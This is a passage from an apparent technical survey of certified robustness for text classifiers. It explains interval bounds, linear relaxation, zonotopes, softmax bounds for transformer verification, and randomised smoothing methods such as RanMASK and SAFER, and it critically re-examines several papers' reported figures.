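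Enlarging a network's weights could increase its margin, but it would also increase G. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training. This keeps the overall constant at 1 or below, so a larger margin always means a larger certified radius.

On AG News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of articles at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2, and ran about 10,000 times faster than existing approaches. These figures are low. AG News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always answered "sports" would have a certified accuracy of 25% at any distance, which LipsLev beats only at distance 1. Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that a single edit has the worst possible effect in every layer, which is probably far too pessimistic.

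Huang and colleagues reported 87.1% on the same dataset, but for a much easier problem. They allowed one neighbouring key per character, so a text of 722 characters has at most 722 variants with a single typo. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, the same text has over 40,000 neighbours at Levenshtein distance 1.

### Growth bounds: certificate or training penalty?

Bouri and Saoud bound the effect of each input coordinate separately. Their growth bound matrix (GBM) contains, for each output i and input j, a number Mᵢⱼ that the slope of output i with respect to input j never exceeds in size. Therefore

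|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

This inequality is sound and could certify individual inputs. In the example with "good", both slopes are 1. Replacing "good" with "nice" changes the coordinates by 0.2 and 0.1, so the score drops by at most 0.3 and stays at or above 0.1. For "fine", the changes are 0.4 and 0.3, and the bound guarantees only a score of at least −0.3. The true score is 0.3 because the rise in y offsets most of the fall in x, but the inequality treats both changes as lowering the score.

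Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the Mᵢⱼ to the training loss and then attack the trained network, but they do not use the inequality to certify test reviews. They report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. These numbers match the results under an attack called PSO, in which their LSTM scored 84.3% and the one trained with IBP scored 67.6%, so they are accuracies under attack rather than certified accuracies.

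Another limitation is that the LSTM bound covers only one step, from one word and the previous state to the next state. A certificate for a whole review would have to bound the effect of a changed word through every later step.

GBM looks useful as a training penalty. With it, the convolutional network kept 90.2% clean accuracy on IMDB and scored between 76.3% and 84.3% under three attacks. The IBP-trained network had 81.7% clean accuracy and scored about 76% under each attack. An epoch of LSTM training took 25 seconds with GBM and almost five minutes with IBP. But a stronger attack might lower the GBM-trained network's accuracy further, while a certificate from IBP would still hold.

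Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. They bound the second derivatives by numbers Tᵢⱼₖ and allow the output to change by

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|,

where δ is the change in the input. They present this as a tighter guarantee, but for a given network it can only be looser. The first sum already bounds the whole change, because M limits the slopes everywhere, and the second sum is never negative. Penalising curvature may still produce a better network.

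The experiments do not establish that it does. The paper reports "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics, but this figure again matches a result under the PSO attack. It can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had already classified correctly. As a share of all texts, the result is 0.907 × 63.3%, or about 57%.

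The GBM figure in the same comparison, 67.3%, is taken from the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts only as a random sample. If that sample included texts that the network misclassified, S-GBT's reported gain of 23.4 points over GBM becomes a loss of about 10. The same correction would put S-GBT below GBM for both datasets, both types of network and all three attacks. Neither paper reports the share of inputs that its inequality certifies, so on this evidence both methods are training penalties, not certificates.

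### Texts of unlimited length

The methods so far certify a text of known length, but a chatbot's context may keep growing, and an attacker can add to it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked when IBP can cover contexts of every length at once. They trained eight types of network on IMDB reviews cut off at 512 words. Three were Mamba, which reads text of any length with a state of fixed size, and two relatives, S4D-type and minGRU-type. The others were an LSTM, a GRU (a similar recurrent network), a version of S4D whose state contains complex numbers that rotate at each step, a convolutional network, and a model that ignores word order.

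In Mamba and its two relatives, each number h in the state follows the rule

h ← a · h + u,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains and u comes from the current word. If a is fixed and u is uncertain by ±q, the radius r of the range for h follows r ← a · r + q and settles at q/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and q = 0.1 it never exceeds 1, however long the text is. In Mamba a also depends on the current word, which adds a term to the radius, but the range still settles.

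Other networks mix the numbers in their state at each step, and boxes can then give very loose bounds. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two numbers, in which each step rotates the state and shrinks it to 85% of its length. An upright box around a rotated box is larger than the rotated box, so the box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step although the state shrinks. If the input is uncertain by ±ε, the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but after 50 steps the box extends to more than 22,000ε.

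LSTMs and GRUs had a similar problem in practice. Xie and Alanwar shifted the vector of a single word and measured the largest shift they could certify. For a word 16 steps before the end, that shift was at most about a ten-thousandth of the one for the last word. For words 128 or more steps before the end, IBP did not certify any shift.

To cover unlimited contexts, Xie and Alanwar placed a passage before the review, repeated it any number of times, and let synonyms replace every word independently in each copy. Ordinary training gave no certificates against synonyms. Certified training on texts of limited length can miss uncertainty that builds up over longer texts, because it can lower the worst-case loss by making parts of the state change very slowly. Suppose each word multiplies the existing uncertainty by a = 0.9999 and adds 1 − a. After 512 words the radius is only 0.05, but over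 an unlimited text it approaches 1. Xie and Alanwar therefore include a bound for every number of copies in the training loss.

With this remedy and a limit on how slow the state may become, the minGRU-type networks had 83.7% clean accuracy and were certified for every number of copies on 72.2% of reviews, averaged over three training runs. The certified share was only 2.8 points higher without any added passage. With the same changes, Mamba kept almost all its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

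Although these certificates hold for every length, each covers only repetitions of one given passage and its synonyms. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any sequence built from a set of 8 words, they certified no reviews. The networks with a limit on slowness also retained no detectable information about the review after 4,096 neutral words. A prediction that no longer depends on the review is easy to keep stable but of little use.

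### Why intervals loosen with depth

IBP gives each number its own range and discards the relations between the numbers. Suppose two units in a layer both output x, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4 because it allows one unit to be at its minimum while the other is at its maximum. The same problem occurs in the radius formula, which uses the absolute values of the weights, so uncertainties add up even where the actual changes cancel.

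Each layer takes the inflated ranges of the previous one as its input, so the excess multiplies. Twelve layers that each applied Xie and Alanwar's rotation would enlarge a box about ninefold, while shrinking any actual change in the input to 14% of its size. A recurrent network adds a step for every word, so the excess builds up over a long text as it does in a deep network. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies systems that read text in images, makes this point about verifiers that unroll LSTMs. This buildup may also explain why Jia and colleagues certified 63.0% of reviews for their LSTM and 74.2% for their convolutional network.

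Certified training counteracts the growth by favouring weights that keep the ranges narrow. In one artificial task, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while any word could replace those in between. It reached a certified accuracy of 100%, but the sequences had at most ten words.

This has not been enough for large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose. Methods that keep linear relations between the numbers give tighter bounds but need much more computation. Xie and Alanwar found that one such method, CROWN, still gave useful bounds for LSTMs and GRUs at a distance of 64 words, where plain intervals certified nothing, but each bound took almost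 three minutes.

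## Certifying recurrent networks and transformers against shifts of the word vectors

Without certified training, plain intervals prove almost nothing about a deep network or a long text, so researchers developed tighter bounds to verify LSTMs and transformers. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and today's chatbots, updates every word's vector in each layer using the vectors of all the other words. Most researchers also changed the perturbation set. They let the vectors of one or more words move anywhere within an ε-ball and searched for the certified radius, the largest ε at which the label provably stays the same. A binary search finds this radius by doubling ε until the proof fails and then narrowing down the point of failure.

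The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ1 is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. Suppose a verifier has shown that the margin of the right label is at least Λ·x + Δ throughout the ball, where x is the word's vector, Λ is a list of slopes and Δ is a constant. With x₀ as the original vector, the margin is then never lower than

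Λ·x₀ + Δ − ε‖Λ‖,

where ‖Λ‖ is the straight-line length of Λ for an ℓ2 ball, the sum of the slopes' sizes for ℓ∞, and the largest of those sizes for ℓ1.

In the earlier example with the one-word review "good", the score was 0.4 and both slopes were 1. Λ has length 1.41, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.4/1.41, or about 0.28. The ball contains "nice", which is 0.22 away, but not "fine", which is 0.5 away, although the classifier also labels "fine" correctly.

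### Linear relaxation and zonotopes

Real networks are nonlinear, so a verifier has to replace each nonlinear step with something simpler that still contains all the true values. Linear relaxation bounds each number in the network from below and above by linear functions of the input.

Take r = ReLU(x) − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Transformers contain many expressions of this kind because they add each layer's input back to its output. The true values of r run from 0 to 1. For the upper bound on ReLU(x), linear relaxation uses the straight line through the two endpoints, (x + 1)/2. For the lower bound, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid. With α = 1,

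x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, and therefore 0 ≤ r ≤ (1 − x)/2.

These bounds give a range of exactly 0 to 1. An interval method instead combines the range of ReLU(x), 0 to 1, with the range of x, −1 to 1, as if the two were unrelated.

A zonotope instead captures the relation by representing each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Here x is the noise term e. ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so a zonotope can represent it as 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′, where the new noise term e′ covers the uncertainty that the ReLU adds. Subtracting x gives 0.25 − 0.5e + 0.25e′.

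| Method | Range for ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|
| True values | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | −1 to 1 |

Both methods give tighter bounds than intervals because they keep x, or its noise term e, as a symbol in the subtraction, so part of it cancels. The last two rows show that the choice of α matters.

Zonotopes also pass through affine layers without loss, while boxes in general do not, as *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) points out. The rotation that made Xie and Alanwar's boxes grow at every step would rotate a zonotope without enlarging it. However, each nonlinear step can add noise terms. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, traces the first use of zonotopes on neural networks to 2018 and notes that verifiers occasionally remove some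 terms to stay fast.

Linear relaxation can run backward or forward through the network. CROWN works backward from the margin, replacing each layer's values with linear functions of the previous layer's values until only the word vectors remain. Positive and negative weights can cancel along the way. A forward pass is faster but loses some of this cancellation, because it chooses an upper or lower bound at every layer without accounting for how later layers use the value.

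### Recurrent networks

An LSTM controls its state with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a quantity to keep. When a word's vector moves, both the gate and the quantity it multiplies become uncertain. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) uses gradient descent to find two planes that enclose each of these products, then works backward from the last word to the first. The paper describes the method as the first to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks.

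Most of the measurements use images of handwritten digits, cut into slices that the network reads one after another. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units reading 4 slices, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.020, while an attack needed an average shift of 0.255, about 13 times as large. With 14 slices the ratio rose to 32, so the bounds became less informative as the sequence grew.

For text, one study computed a separate ℓ2 radius for each word of a question, using an LSTM that classifies questions by the type of answer they ask for. A smaller radius means that the classifier is guaranteed to tolerate only smaller changes to that word's vector. In a question about a location, "mountain" had one of the three smallest radii. The method was slow. With 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about four hours at 4 steps each and a day at 14 steps, which is still only a short sentence when each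 word is a step.

*Cert-RNN* (2021) also certifies recurrent networks, but derives the planes from rules instead of searching for them. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM each bend differently for negative inputs, positive inputs and ranges that include zero, so a product of the two needs up to nine cases. Such rules are practical for two inputs, but the softmax in a transformer can have hundreds of inputs.

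### The product of two uncertain numbers

A self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each word's vector. The score for each pair of words i and j is the dot product of the query of i and the key of j. The softmax turns the scores of word i into positive weights that sum to 1. The new vector of word i is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

If the vector of "good" moves, its query, key and value all move. The attention score of "good" with itself is then the product of an uncertain query and an uncertain key, and the averaging step multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. After one layer, every word's vector is uncertain, even if only one vector moved at the start.

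Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, gave a formula for enclosing these products. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_x·y + x·l_y − l_x·l_y.

A similar argument gives the upper plane xy ≤ l_x·y + x·u_y − l_x·u_y. The verifier can compute both planes directly, without the search that POPQORN needs.

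When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −x − y − 1. At (0, 0) it gives −1, although the true product is 0. No other lower plane can do better at this point, because the product is −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a plane that is at most −1 at those two points is also at most −1 halfway between them. The error at the centre is half the width of x's range times half the width of y's range. Halving both ranges reduces it to a quarter, which is why small balls are much easier to certify than large ones. Errors also grow quickly with depth, because wider ranges from one layer produce much larger errors in the next.

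Away from the centre, the verifier does have a choice. The plane x + y − 1 is also a valid lower bound.

| Point (x, y) | True product | Plane −x − y − 1 | Plane x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. They showed that it has the smallest possible average error, but the second plane and every weighted mixture of the two have the same average error. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, argue that the plane should be tight at the input with the smallest margin, where a proof succeeds or fails, rather than on average. Nobody knows this input in advance, but a verifier can adjust the mixture in every product to maximize the proven margin. With adjustable planes, they verified 85% of the cases that existing methods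 could not.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by another route. If P and Q are the two lower planes, the higher of them at each point is

max(P, Q) = P + ReLU(Q − P).

The maximum of the two lower-bounding planes, P + ReLU(Q − P), is a tighter bound than either plane alone. But it bends where the planes meet, and keeping every bend would make the computation grow exponentially. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(Q − P) gives a single plane, (1 − α)P + αQ. The verifier can then choose α with existing techniques for ReLU networks.

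### The softmax

The softmax computes a word's weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If there are two words and both scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight of the first word lies between 0.12 and 0.88. An interval method bounds each exponential between 0.37 and 2.72 and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44, which gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, even though a weight can never exceed 1. The bounds are loose because the method bounds the numerator and denominator separately, ignoring that the same exponential appears in both.

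Shi and colleagues use lines instead of ranges, which helps, but they still bound the softmax one operation at a time. They bound each exponential, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply using the planes above. They must also keep the exponential's lower line positive, because otherwise the denominator might reach zero and the bound would be infinite.

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the softmax as a single function. A word's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its extremes occur at known corners of the box of possible scores. *GaLileo* uses these corners to calculate a slope for each score separately, which takes 2n cases for n words, while directly extending the older rules would take up to 3ⁿ. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) replaces the softmax bounds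 with curved ones and uses planes that touch them. These planes improved on the older linear bounds for image models and for a transformer trained on film-review sentences.

A verifier needs the smallest value of a sum c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, where the p are the softmax weights and the c measure how each word's value affects the margin, rather than a separate bound for each weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact minimum given only a range for each score. If all scores but one are fixed, raising that score moves the sum in only one direction, so the minimum is reached with each score at either the top or the bottom of its range. The words with the smallest c get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest. After sorting the words by c, the verifier only has to check the n + 1 possible places to switch from highest to lowest scores, instead of all 2ⁿ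 combinations.

For example, let three words have c = −1, 0 and 2, with all scores between 0 and 1. The sum is 0.33 when every score is 0, −0.15 when the first is raised to 1, −0.11 when the first two are, and 0.33 when all three are, so the exact minimum is −0.15.

Tightening this bound requires information about how the scores vary together, which their separate ranges do not contain.

### Certified radii for sentiment classifiers

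Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers on SST and Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They let one word's vector vary at a time and averaged the results over all positions in ten correctly classified test sentences of up to 32 words. For comparison, they also tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. The table gives average ℓ2 distances.

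| Data and layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

At three layers, linear relaxation certifies a radius about a hundred million times larger than intervals do, but its radius also shrinks with depth. On Yelp it falls to about a seventh from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest word that changes the label stays almost the same. Most of the fall is therefore probably due to the verifier rather than a more fragile network. This is not certain, because a vector that corresponds to no word might change the label at a shorter distance.

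When two word vectors shifted at once, in sentences of up to 16 words, the average radius for the three-layer networks was 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

Running CROWN backward through attention takes a lot of computation because every word depends on every other. Shi and colleagues therefore use a forward pass inside the attention layers and a backward pass everywhere else. On smaller networks this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for a fully backward method, and the radii were almost identical. A fully forward method took 13 seconds, but its radii were up to 40% smaller.

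They also had to remove a step from the networks. A standard transformer repeatedly divides each vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If a verifier cannot rule out that this deviation is close to zero, its bound on the result becomes enormous. For the one-layer network on Yelp, removing the division lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised the average certified radius from 0.019 to 0.483. *GaLileo* and the six-layer experiments of Liu and colleagues make the same change, so their results do not apply to standard transformers. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

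Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, used zonotopes instead. An ordinary zonotope lets each noise term vary freely, which suits an ℓ∞ cube but not an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball. Their verifier, DeepT, adds noise terms with a joint limit, so it can represent such balls exactly at the input. The paper reports average radii 28 times larger than the previous best, but Huang, Wei and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues and does not verify more. The two statements are compatible if the factor of 28 compares DeepT with the faster method that mixes forward and backward passes, which loses precision in deep networks. *GaLileo* supports this reading, because it describes DeepT as more precise but slower than the mixed method.

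Depth remains a problem with zonotopes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a related kind of set on an artificial four-layer transformer. Propagating the set layer by layer certified 12.5% of queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3, with ε at only 0.005. Approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function restored the certificates. However, the paper estimated the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which can miss a larger error, so the restored certificates are not sound proofs.

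### Gains since 2024

*GaLileo* reports certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues on SST and Yelp, with similar running time. It also certifies shifts of three or more words at once, whereas earlier work certified at most two.

Liu and colleagues tested transformers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. They computed 140 radii for each of ten models, always for an ℓ1 shift of a single word. A simple rule for choosing α in each product gave radii up to 1.8 times those of Shi and colleagues in the six-layer networks. Searching for the best values of α gave radii up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues', and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. For one-layer networks, the gains were small or absent.

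The search is slow. Computing a radius for the six-layer SST model took 11 seconds on average with the planes of Shi and colleagues, 13 seconds with the rule and 16 minutes with the search. For TinyBERT on the same data, the search took almost five minutes.

The largest gains are also not typical. In a separate comparison on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the search raised the proven margin by an average of 0.5%, the curved softmax bounds by 1.2%, and both together by 1.6%. The two improvements add up because they address different steps, but gains this small would only help inputs that the older method had almost certified.

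Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested Vertex-Softmax on small attention networks that read an image as a series of patches; it has not certified a text model. When the task was to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches and ε = 0.03, it certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, it certified 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN. On pictures of clothing, with a complete attention block, combining it with CROWN raised the certified share from 5.6% to 14.0%.

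They tested their method on artificial attention problems with different numbers of tokens, trying to certify 600 problems at each length. It certified 18% of the problems with 4 tokens, 0.7% of those with 16, and none with 32 or more. Its bounds were still the tightest at every length, but an exact softmax did not make up for loose score ranges. These results suggest that the method might fail on longer texts such as film reviews, many of which have several hundred tokens.

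### What a certified radius covers

A radius is measured in the units of one model's word vectors, and these units differ between models. To judge a radius, a user therefore needs to know how far apart the words are in that model. In the one-layer Yelp network with standard rescaling, the nearest word that changed the label was on average 15.4 away. In the modified network, which was almost equally accurate, the average was 1.0. A radius of 0.5 would be large for the modified network and tiny for the standard one.

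The simplest way to check what a certificate covers is to list the words inside the ball. There may be few or none because of the embedding gap, and if there are none, the certificate covers only the original sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but neither they nor Shi and colleagues report how many words their balls contain. In the three-layer Yelp network, the certified radius is one fifteenth of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, so the certificate leaves a wide range of possible replacements undecided.

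When only one word changes, no replacement needs to be left undecided. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a computer can try each word at the chosen position and run the classifier. At 31 classifications a second, this would take 16 minutes, the same as the search of Liu and colleagues, and a graphics processor can run a six-layer classifier much faster. The result is exact and covers every word, however far its vector is from the original. For text, a radius for a single word therefore adds little to what enumeration can prove. It is more useful for sound or images, where every point in the ball is a possible input.

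Allowing two words to change already gives 900 million combinations for each pair of positions, so a proof over a region of word vectors could save a great deal of work. But a ball that covers a list of synonyms must reach the farthest one, and therefore also contains every nearer word, including any antonyms among them. If the classifier correctly gives an antonym a different label, no sound verifier can certify the ball. A region drawn tightly around the listed synonyms avoids much of this problem.

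Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers against synonym attacks that could replace every word of a long sequence. They report a high success rate on sequences for which trying all the combinations would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. This is the closest that work on transformers comes to the synonym certificates of Jia and colleagues. But if enumeration is at most 1,000 times slower, these sequences must have far fewer combinations than the 10³¹ variants of a typical IMDB review.

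Like IBP, all these methods assume a fixed sequence length, so they may not cover even a synonym substitution. Models such as TinyBERT split rare words into pieces. If a synonym has more pieces than the word it replaces, the sequence gets longer, and its vectors are not in any ball around the original ones.

Radii may be more useful for showing which words a classifier depends on. SST includes human sentiment ratings for single words, and Shi and colleagues scored each word from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative. In 100 sentences, the words with the largest radii relative to the length of their vectors averaged 0.01, so almost all were neutral. When they chose the least important words by the slope of the classifier's output instead, the average was 0.40. The words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the steepest slopes.

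## Statistical certificates from randomised smoothing

The verifiers described so far compute bounds through every layer of a network, and the bounds loosen as layers and words are added. Randomised smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs. It builds a new classifier that takes a vote over the original's predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text, and it derives a certificate from the vote. In 2020 *SAFER* applied this method from computer vision to text and claimed the first practically useful certificates for a model as large as BERT.

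### From a vote to a certificate

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier around it.

1. Draw random copies of the text, for example by hiding most of its words.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Draw a new, larger set of copies and count how many receive that label. The count gives a lower confidence bound on the probability that a random copy receives it. If 4,780 of 5,000 copies do, the probability is at least about 0.95, with 95% confidence.
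4. Work out how far any permitted change to the text could lower this probability. If it stays above one half, no other label can win the vote, and the certificate holds.

Step 3 needs new copies because a label chosen for doing well on one set will tend to look too good on that set. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the copies, which determines the calculation in step 4.

### The masking certificate

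*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts to text a method that hides random pixels of an image. The adapted method, RanMASK, keeps a random s of a text's n words and replaces the rest with a mask token.

Suppose an attacker replaces d words. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(n−d, s) of them avoid all the replaced words. In those cases the masked copy of the altered text is identical to the masked copy of the original, so the base classifier gives both the same label. The two texts can differ only in the remaining copies, so the probability of any label changes by at most

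Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s).

Take a 20-word sentence, a choice between two labels, and copies that keep two words. There are 190 possible copies. With a lower bound of 0.95 for the winning label:

| Replaced words | Copies that avoid them | Δ | Probability after the attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | 0.429 |

The certificate covers at most five replaced words. The new words can be anything, so the certificate requires no synonym list, and a misspelt word counts as a replacement.

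A computer could classify all 190 copies and obtain an exact certificate without statistics. A 43-word news article with four words kept has 123,410 possible copies, so sampling saves a great deal of work.

For one replaced word, Δ is simply s/n. If the method keeps half of the words or more, Δ is at least one half, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify a single replacement. The base classifier therefore has to recognise the label from a small part of the text. Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on masked texts and measured how many replaced words the smoothed classifier tolerated for at least half of 1,000 test texts:

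| Words masked | AG News: accuracy | AG News: replaced words | SST: accuracy | SST: replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news article contains many clues to its topic, so four visible words are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a film-review sentence may depend on a single word, which 90% masking usually hides.

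The top rows of the table cannot be right. With 40% of the words masked, a replaced word remains visible in 60% of the copies. At most 40% of the copies are unaffected, so no text can pass the test for one replacement. The error arises because the published algorithm raises the number of replacements until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. The main results, five words on AG News and two on SST, should therefore be four and one.

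The bound itself has another weakness. Zeng and colleagues subtract β·Δ instead of Δ, where β is the share of copies with the winning label among those that show at least one replaced word. This is valid if β is computed for the words the attacker replaces, but they averaged it over random positions, found that the average was close to the overall share of copies with the winning label, and used that share for every text.

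An attacker does not choose positions at random. Suppose that five of the 20 words carry the sentiment, and that the classifier correctly labels all 85 copies that show at least one of them and 90 of the other 105. The share of correct labels is then 175/190, or 0.921, and the shortcut gives 0.921 − 0.921 × 0.447 = 0.509, which certifies five replacements. That certificate would be false, because an attacker who replaces those five words could change the label of all 85 copies and leave only 90 of 190 correct. Subtracting Δ alone gives 0.474, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the method correctly does not certify the sentence.

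RanMASK also improved accuracy under attack. On AG News with 90% masking, the smoothed classifier had 55.1% accuracy against TextFooler, compared with 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. Averaging the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes gave 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues note that voting can mislead attacks that use small changes in a score to guide their search, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack.

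### Synonym substitution

*SAFER* alters copies of the input by replacing each word with a random word from its perturbation set of up to 100 related words. This set is usually larger than the list of synonyms an attacker may use. If the perturbation sets of "good" and "fine" share 99 of their 100 words, replacing one word with the other hardly changes the distribution of the copies.

For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its perturbation set and that of any permitted synonym, as a share of the set. If the attacker can replace every word, no label's probability can change by more than

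1 − (the product of q over all words).

The winning label can lose this amount and the runner-up can gain it, so the gap between them must exceed twice the amount. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, the amount is 0.096, so the gap must exceed 0.19. With an overlap of 0.95, the gap must exceed 0.80. *SAFER* adds an allowance for sampling error, about 0.05 for two labels and 5,000 copies at 99% confidence. It also proves that no better bound is possible from the two labels' probabilities alone.

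The bound can work for a long review because swapping many of its words does not reduce the margin. *SAFER* groups words linked by a chain of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 members, the whole group is the perturbation set of every word in it. All the overlaps are then 1, so swapping words within the group does not change the distribution. Only swaps of words from larger groups reduce the margin.

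The size limit on these sets involves a trade-off, shown here for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Largest perturbation set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, but they also put less suitable words into the copies. With BERT as the base classifier and a limit of 100, certified accuracy was 87.35% on 1,250 reviews, allowing every word to be replaced at once. On Amazon product reviews, the convolutional network reached 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

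Masking and synonym smoothing both rely on the idea that two texts which often produce identical copies must receive similar votes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a version of masking that hides each token independently, and notes that the resulting bound closely resembles *SAFER*'s.

WordDP (2021) instead uses differential privacy, which was first developed to limit what a published statistic reveals about any one person. A random procedure is differentially private if a permitted change to its input can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The most probable label therefore remains the most probable after any permitted change if its original probability is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. According to Zhang and colleagues, WordDP and *SAFER* both handle only synonym substitution and assume that all synonyms are equally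 likely.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) introduced CISS, which combines interval bounds with random noise added to vectors instead of words. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, CISS certified 82% to 85% of IMDB reviews with BERT, depending on the noise level. On reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT, its certified accuracy was 25.6%, compared with 83.8% for *SAFER*.

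### Reordering and changes to the vectors

*Text-CRS* (Zhang and colleagues) uses a different kind of noise for each of four operations. For synonym substitution, it makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones and measures each replacement by how many steps it moves down a list ordered by similarity. When the top two labels have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the strongest noise setting certifies a total of about 196 steps, so an attacker could replace each of 49 words with any of its four closest synonyms without changing the prediction.

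To certify against reordering, the method shuffles words within groups. At the highest setting the group is the whole text, and the certificate becomes trivial because a complete shuffle produces the same distribution of copies whatever the original order, so no reordering can change the vote. For the same reason, the smoothed classifier cannot distinguish "The film is good, not bad" from "The film is bad, not good". With BERT and a complete shuffle, 91.8% of IMDB reviews were correctly classified and certified, while ordinary BERT classified 91.5% correctly. Most long reviews evidently contain enough clues besides word order, but a classifier of short messages may need it.

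For insertion, *Text-CRS* shuffles the text and adds normally distributed noise of strength σ to the word vectors. If p and p′ are the probability bounds for the two leading labels, the certified distance is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)),

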